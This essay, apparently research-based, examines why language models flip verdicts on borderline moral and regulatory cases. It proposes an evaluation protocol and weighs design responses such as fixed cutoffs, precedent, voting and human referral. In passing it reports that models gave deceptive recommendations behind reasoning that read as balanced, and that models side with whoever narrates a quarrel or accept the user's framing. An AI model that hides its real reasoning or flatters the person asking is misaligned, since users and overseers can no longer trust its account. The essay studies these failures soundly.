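Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, argues that disagreement between models about borderline cases is a bug rather than appropriate humility about a hard question. The paper uses individual conditions from the EU's AI Act, guidance by the US financial regulator FINRA and the rules for an AI agent that handles credit, rather than moral cases. Four models had to say whether each condition could be checked by a fixed procedure or needed judgement. For example, "Logs are retained for 24 months" needs only a simple check, but "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgement.

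The models agreed almost perfectly on a separate set of clear examples but much less on the regulations. Rhodes then compared borderline conditions, on which the four models had disagreed, with controls, on which they had all agreed. Rhodes reworded the conditions, either with neutral templates or by having another model paraphrase them, and measured how often each model contradicted itself.

| Model | Templates: borderline | Templates: control | Paraphrases: borderline | Paraphrases: control |
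| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |

The result for Claude Opus is striking, but the results for the other models are mixed. With the templates, Llama contradicted itself more often on the controls. Random variation between runs explains little of the flipping, because Opus, GPT-4o and Llama gave the same labels 97 to 99% of the time when Rhodes repeated the original test months later.

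Rhodes argues that humble models would hedge, wouldn't lean in one direction, and would give the same label however the condition was worded. The models failed on all three counts. But the instructions forbade hedging, so its absence isn't evidence either way. It also isn't obvious that a humble judge would be stable. Wright expects competent people to have weak and unstable opinions about borderline cases, so a model that flips on 33% of them and 5% of the controls is doing roughly what the defence from vagueness predicts. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a condition that one model is unstable on is more likely to end up among the ones they disagree on.

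The way the models disagreed also looks a lot like vagueness. Of the 231 conditions from the regulations, GPT-4o classed 41 as checkable and Llama classed 145. Llama's list included all but two of GPT-4o's 41. If the two lists were unrelated, about 15 would have been missing. The models seem to have ranked the conditions in much the same way but set different thresholds, like two people who disagree about how bald a man must be to count as bald.

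The line moved when the subject changed, which doesn't look like vagueness. By Rhodes's reference labels, in the regulations GPT-4o wrongly classed 1% of the conditions that need judgement as checkable, but in the agent's rules it did so for 71%. The other three models shifted in the same direction. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they mention data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". If so, the models were responding to how the rules looked rather than to what it would take to check them. This shift is better evidence of a bug than the 33%.

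### Can a model tell that a case is borderline?

This prediction has the least evidence, because most of these experiments made the model choose a side. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, 21% of the replies to the unaltered stories contained no verdict. These replies would support the defence only if they were mainly about the stories on which the models' verdicts also flip, since a model that avoids verdicts in general is just being evasive.

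Their test of reasoning models is more encouraging. In about 46% of the written reasoning, the model checked its conclusion or considered changing it. When one model did this for a dilemma, the others did so for the same dilemma 85% of the time, so the models seem to have reacted to something about the dilemma. Dilemmas that prompted this rechecking under all three ways of asking got consistent verdicts 38% of the time, compared with 76% for dilemmas that never prompted it.

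But models' answers don't always reflect this uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning behind a recommendation, with the recommendation removed, and asked it to guess the outcome. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only 53% when it was deceptive, barely better than chance. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, yet the model that wrote it gave its final choice a probability of more than 0.9.

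### A test that an evaluator could run

None of these experiments tests all four predictions on the same cases. An evaluator could do so as follows.

1. Write several dozen series like Amputations, each running from a clear "no" to a clear "yes", with most of the steps in the middle. Stick to one scale per series and state all the relevant facts.

2. Before testing the model, ask a panel of people for a verdict on each case and whether any further information would help them decide. Treat a case as borderline if between 30% and 70% of the panel permit the act and most say that no further fact would settle it. Treat it as clear if nearly everyone agrees.

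3. Write a control version of each series that states the cutoff. For instance, tell the model that a hospital's policy allows the operation if it saves at least 1,000 people, and ask whether the policy allows it for 900. This question has a definite answer, so a model that flips on it is noisy or has misread the question.

4. Write about ten wordings of each case. Change the names, the sentence structure, the order of the options and the place of the instructions, and have people check that the facts are still the same. Leave out details that could matter morally, such as a family relationship.

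5. Run every wording 100 times, in fresh conversations and at the temperature that users will get. Let r be the rate of permitting under one wording and R the average rate over all the wordings. The total variation then splits into two parts:

   R(1 − R) = the average of r(1 − r) + the variance of r.

The average of r(1 − r) measures flips between identical runs, and the variance of r measures the effect of wording. If two wordings have rates of 90% and 10%, the total is 0.25, with 0.09 from repetition and 0.16 from wording. For the wordings that moved one of Libert and colleagues' models by 99 points, nearly all of the total would come from wording.

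6. Compare the borderline cases with the clear ones and the controls. Flips should be common only in the borderline cases. (If a model never flips in 100 runs, its true rate of flipping could still be as high as about 3%.)

7. Test each kind of rewording for direction. Count the cases in which it changes the majority verdict from "impermissible" to "permissible", and those in which it does the opposite. If there are 20 changes in total, 15 or more in the same direction would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Take at most one change from each series, because neighbouring cases tend to move together.

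8. In separate conversations, ask the model whether each case is clearly permissible, clearly impermissible or borderline. Check its answers against the panel's and against its own flips. A model that calls everything borderline fails this test.

9. Put each series into a single conversation as well, to look for reversals.

The results would point to different explanations:

| What the evaluator finds | Likely explanation |
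| --- | --- |
| Flips only in borderline cases, in both directions, and the model calls those cases borderline | Vagueness |
| Flips between identical runs in clear cases or controls | Noise |
| The same rewording pushes verdicts the same way in many series | Bias |
| Steady verdicts for each wording that differ between wordings, with no common direction | A cutoff that moves with the wording |

Many models will probably show more than one of these patterns. Suppose a model flips only in borderline cases, but nine out of ten flips favour whoever is telling the story. Vagueness can explain why either verdict was possible in each case, but not why nearly all the flips favoured the storyteller.

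## What should a system do with a borderline case?

People already act on verdicts like these. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", the central question in an American insurance dispute. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, the model gave an unqualified yes, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Someone who sees only one answer can't tell that the model also gives the other.

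### What flipping costs

Suppose hospitals consult a model before unusual operations, and in half of its runs it permits amputating a patient's arm to save 1,000 lives. Two surgeons with identical cases will get opposite answers half the time. When that happens and both follow the advice, one patient loses his arm and the other keeps his because of a random draw. Even if neither answer was false, nobody can give either patient a reason why he was treated differently from the other.

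When the verdict rate is lower, flipping favours whoever keeps asking. If the model permits the operation in 30% of runs and a surgeon asks n times in fresh conversations, the probability that she gets at least one "permissible" is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.83 for five attempts and 0.97 for ten. She can show the hospital the transcript she prefers. Even with a verdict rate of 5%, five attempts produce at least one "permissible" 23% of the time.

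Courts prevent endless appeals by making their rulings final. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, points out that two courts would be enough to allow endless appeals if each could reverse the other. In England in 1616, the Court of Chancery and the Court of King's Bench both claimed powers of roughly this kind. Endicott thinks such a system would fail at one of the basic jobs of law, since people can't follow the law if disputes never end. A user who can always start a new conversation can similarly keep appealing a system's verdict until she gets the one she wants.

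### A million raves

Judges also have to decide borderline cases. Britain's Criminal Justice and Public Order Act (1994) let the police stop a "rave", which it defined partly by whether the music was likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. Endicott imagines a million organisers in court on the same day, all charged with refusing to turn their music off, from the first, who "tormented all of Shropshire", to the last, who played "Greensleeves" on his Walkman. Each concert was identical to the one before, except that it was imperceptibly quieter.

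The judge can only convict or acquit, so at some point he must convict one organiser and acquit the next, who did practically the same thing. Endicott makes this judge Hercules, the imaginary superhuman judge that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used to argue that even hard cases have right answers. Hercules has to justify each decision by principles that fit the rest of the law, but no such principle explains why a difference that nobody can hear should separate a conviction from an acquittal.

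Endicott concludes that courts can't always treat like cases alike. He makes a similar argument about defendants whom the state must prosecute "within a reasonable time". Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, notes that this second argument relies on the premise that a single day never makes a difference, and most theorists of vagueness reject such premises. But Asgeirsson thinks Endicott could make much the same point using borderline cases alone.

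Endicott argues that a judge who decides a borderline case is still doing his job, because courts have a separate duty to resolve disputes that the law doesn't settle. The verdict is valuable because it ends the dispute, even if the law didn't require it. A model that gives advice doesn't usually have this duty. Systems that have to act are more like courts. For example, a moderation system must either remove a post or leave it up.

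### Fixing a line

The simplest way to stop the flipping is to choose a cutoff, such as 1,000 lives, publish it and have every run apply it. Surgeons with the same case then get the same answer however often they ask, and the verdict changes only once as the number of lives rises. Epistemicists have good reason to accept this because some fixed verdict is always expected to do at least as well as alternating. Indeterminists can accept any admissible cutoff, as long as the developer presents it as a decision, not a discovery.

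But precise rules can be arbitrary in a different way. Endicott points out that Parliament could have defined a rave as music above a set number of decibels, at a set distance, for a set number of minutes. That definition would have covered some concerts there was no good reason to stop, missed some there was good reason to stop, or both. A threshold of 1,000 lives would similarly ignore whether the man had agreed to the operation.

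Precise rules don't remove all vagueness either. An Ontario regulation forbade catching a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least 5 cm long. Endicott asks what the law requires when a curved tibia measures 4 cm with a ruler and 6 cm with a tape. Similarly, the hospital would have to decide whether saving a patient who will die next week anyway counts as saving a life.

A designer could avoid choosing a number by telling the model to forbid whatever isn't clearly permissible. Courts do something similar when they read criminal statutes narrowly, and Dworkin argued that a rule of this kind could stop vague wording from leaving the law unsettled. Endicott replies that "clearly" is vague too. The model's verdicts would therefore still flip, but at the edge between borderline and clearly permissible cases. That may still be an improvement if wrongly permitting an operation is much worse than wrongly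 forbidding one.

### Following earlier rulings

The system could instead record its rulings and follow them, as courts follow precedent. This would extend Williams's mind-making from one conversation to all of them. Contextualists like Soames can support it too, because they think a ruling helps determine what a vague word covers.

One ruling can settle many cases. If the system has permitted the operation for 5,000 lives and forbidden it for 800, monotonicity requires it to permit the operation for any number above 5,000 and forbid it for any number below 800. Only the cases in between are still open, and each new ruling on one of them leaves fewer.

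The drawback is that the first few rulings matter too much. Suppose the borderline cases run from 500 lives to 50,000, and the first surgeon to ask could save 40,000. If the model happens to forbid the operation, that one random draw settles most of the borderline cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* calls this kind of problem "interpretive lock-in". It describes how courts limit the problem by deciding only what the dispute in front of them requires, or by declining to rule until the wider debate has matured.

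It is also unclear how many new cases a precedent covers. If a permission for 5,000 lives covered every case that differed by one life from a case already covered, then by the sorites argument it would also cover a single life. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* suggests giving the model a set of decided examples and asking which of them a new case most resembles. This fits Endicott's view that a vague word applies to whatever is sufficiently similar to its standard examples. But the answer depends on how one measures similarity. A case with 2,500 lives is closer to one with 800 than to one with 5,000 by absolute difference, but closer to the one with 5,000 by ratio.

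### Taking a majority

A majority vote over many runs needs neither a rule nor a record. How well it works depends on how close the verdict rate is to one half. This table gives the probability that a surgeon who asks five times gets at least one "permissible":

| Rate of permitting in a single run | One run per answer | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 101 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 83% | 59% | under 0.1% |
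| 0.45 | 95% | 93% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Taking a majority vote over enough runs nearly eliminates flips when the model gives one verdict clearly more often than the other, but it doesn't reduce them when the verdicts split evenly, which is where people most need help.

Voting is better at preventing reversals. In the earlier series with rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, independent verdicts produced a reversal 41% of the time. When each verdict is the majority of 101 runs, only the middle one is still uncertain, and neither outcome for it creates a reversal.

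A majority vote over repeated runs of the same prompt can't correct for the effect of its wording, though the system could reword the question before each vote. Adding more runs also doesn't make the verdict more likely to be true if they all make the same errors because they share the same weights. Epistemicists will also object that a bare majority is too low a bar when wrongly permitting an act is worse than wrongly forbidding it. A degree theorist could defend voting as a way to choose the more permissible option, but only if how often the system gives each verdict tracked the degree of permissibility, and we have no reason to expect that it does.

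### Saying that the case is borderline

The model could also tell the surgeon that the case is borderline and give her the reasons on each side. Nearly all the theories support this. Epistemicists think the answer can't be known and the model shouldn't imply otherwise, and most indeterminists think "this is a borderline case" is the only answer that is plainly true.

A flat yes or no can hide the fact that a case is borderline, which people need to know. In 2023 a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the Bible as a classic borderline case, but the model's answer makes it look like an ordinary one. The same paper describes an online assistant from the US tax authority that asks people yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Taxpayers may rely on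 the result and learn later that the courts disagree. If the assistant had told them the expense was borderline, they could have asked an accountant.

This response leaves the decision to the user. The surgeon must still operate or refuse, and two surgeons who read the same answer may do opposite things. That is still unequal treatment, but each surgeon can explain her decision and answer for it. The word "borderline" is also vague, so a model may call the operation borderline on one run and clearly impermissible on the next. This flip seems less serious, because either answer gives the surgeon a reason to hesitate.

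### Passing the case to a person

When a borderline case requires a decision, the model can refer it to a person with the authority to decide. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a content-moderation system that does this. The model judges each post under several rewordings of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy, who may then clarify the text.

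The burden of referral depends on how many cases the system refers. Suppose it tries five rewordings of each case, each with the same chance of producing a given verdict, and refers every case without a unanimous verdict. It will refer 94% of cases where the model is equally likely to give either verdict, but also 23% of those where the model gives the same verdict 95% of the time. It will also miss any borderline case on which the model consistently gives the same verdict.

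People aren't perfectly consistent either, as Keswani and colleagues showed in their kidney experiment. Waiting for a person can also do harm. In Libert and colleagues' experiment, the chemical leak continues while the model waits for a manager.

One reason to refer a borderline case to a hospital board is that the board can take responsibility for the decision, explain it to the patient and hear his appeal. This is a better reason than the hope that the board will know the answer, which is mistaken on both epistemicism and indeterminism.

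### Does a judge need a theory of vagueness?

Scott Soames thinks a theory of vagueness affects how judges should decide. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, and a judge has to decide whether the ban covers skateboards. She should allow them if the town wanted to reduce pollution, but not if it wanted to prevent accidents on crowded paths. Soames argues that vague laws are useful because they leave such decisions to later judges, who know more about the particular case.

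He also argues that epistemicists can't explain this. For them, "vehicle" either already covers skateboards or doesn't. A skateboard is more like a car than like things that certainly aren't vehicles, so they would have to say that it probably is a vehicle and that the judge should ban it, whatever the town was trying to achieve.

Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, replies that epistemicists think the use of a word determines its meaning, and the town's purpose may well be part of how the town used "vehicle". If so, the purpose is evidence of where the cutoff lies. Silk then shows that the theories can be combined with unexpected views about law. An epistemicist can consistently allow judges to decide borderline cases either way, and a contextualist can require them to assume that the law had one precise standard all along.

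Silk also thinks a hidden answer would do little to protect the rule of law. People who see judges making decisions that look arbitrary may lose confidence in the courts, and learning that an unknowable fact made one decision correct won't reassure them much.

The same seems true of most of the designer's choices. An epistemicist and an indeterminist could both publish a threshold of 1,000 lives, although the epistemicist would call it a precaution and the indeterminist would call it a decision. They could also agree that the right response depends on what the verdict is for.

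The skateboard example also shows a limit to how much consistency we should want. A model that decides one park's ban covers skateboards and another's doesn't isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the bans may have different purposes. Training it to give the same answer for every park would make it worse at applying the bans.

### Training a model to be decisive

Libert and colleagues recommend using their scores to evaluate models but not, for now, to train them, because training for consistency might make a model rigid. They haven't tested whether it does.

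An experiment at Google DeepMind provides some related evidence. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared its answers in pairs, and the training reinforced the ones it judged better argued.

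The researchers rewarded good arguments, not consistency, but the model became more consistent anyway. It used "must" and "should" more often, and it gave advice much more directly. Its moral judgment didn't improve on any of the three other measures here:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator from both points of view | 45.3% | 44.0% |
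| Accepts a questionable framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The second row shows how a model with stable verdicts can still treat people inconsistently. It could tell each party to a quarrel, every time they asked, that the other was wrong. A tester who repeated only one side's story a hundred times would find no flips.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model learns to reach verdicts in the easiest way, which is to start from the premise in the user's question. This is plausible but untested. They trained only one small model, with one run for each version of the training, and choosing the moral of a fable is quite different from judging an amputation. The results show that a model can become more consistent without judging better, but not that consistency causes bad judgment, since the same training could have affected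 both.

With four worked examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and it sided with both narrators much less often. But it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases, and it called 32 of 587 fairly clear dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5. A developer who teaches a model to recognise borderline cases should therefore check that it doesn't start calling clear cases borderline too.

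### Settling a question without saying so

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a different danger of forcing a model to be decisive. "Ambiguity collapse" happens when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle the matter. The paper uses the term to cover vagueness too. For example, a website may define "harmful content" carefully and still leave it unclear whether many posts are harmful enough to remove. If a model just labels them, a value judgment looks like a neutral application of the policy.

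People and institutions often settle vague questions. When a court does so, it publishes its reasons, and the losing side can often appeal. Models usually have no such procedure, and a model's choice applies to everyone who asks.

More consistent verdicts could make it harder to notice that a system has made a choice in a borderline case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* discusses an experiment in which several models applied rules from Anthropic's "constitution", a list of principles for training a model to criticise and correct its own answers. The models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of the scenarios. The researchers who ran the experiment wanted to reduce the disagreement by tightening the rules or how models interpret them. The paper argues that reasonable people also disagree about what counts as humanity's benefit, and that unanimous models would give the false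 impression that only one answer was possible.

This is a good objection to hiding the choice, but it doesn't support flipping. A surgeon who gets "permissible" from a model that flips sees one unqualified answer and learns nothing about the other side of the argument, just as she would with a model that never flips. Publishing the line, or telling her that the case is borderline, would answer the objection much better than leaving the verdict to chance.

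### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's public guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, combine firm limits with room for judgment. OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the work within both sets of limits (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI says models also need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026).

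A rule can allow no exceptions and still be vague. If a rule forbids a model to help with "serious harm" under any circumstances, no user can override it, but some harms will still be borderline cases of "serious". The model has to judge whether the rule applies to those cases, even though it has no discretion to break it.

Two of the five values in the new Spec seem to favour telling people when a case is borderline. Honesty, as Newsroom America summarises it, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The Spec also asks models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A surgeon can do that better with the reasons on both sides than with a one-word verdict.

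In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the examples in the new Spec don't help much with difficult cases. He writes that many of them have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations all lead to the same verdict. These examples resemble the two ends of a sorites series. Every admissible sharpening gives the right verdict on them, so a model can't learn from them what to do in the middle. In a more useful example, a surgeon would ask about saving 1,000 lives, and the example would specify whether the model should give a verdict, follow an earlier one, call the case borderline or refer her to the hospital's ethics board.
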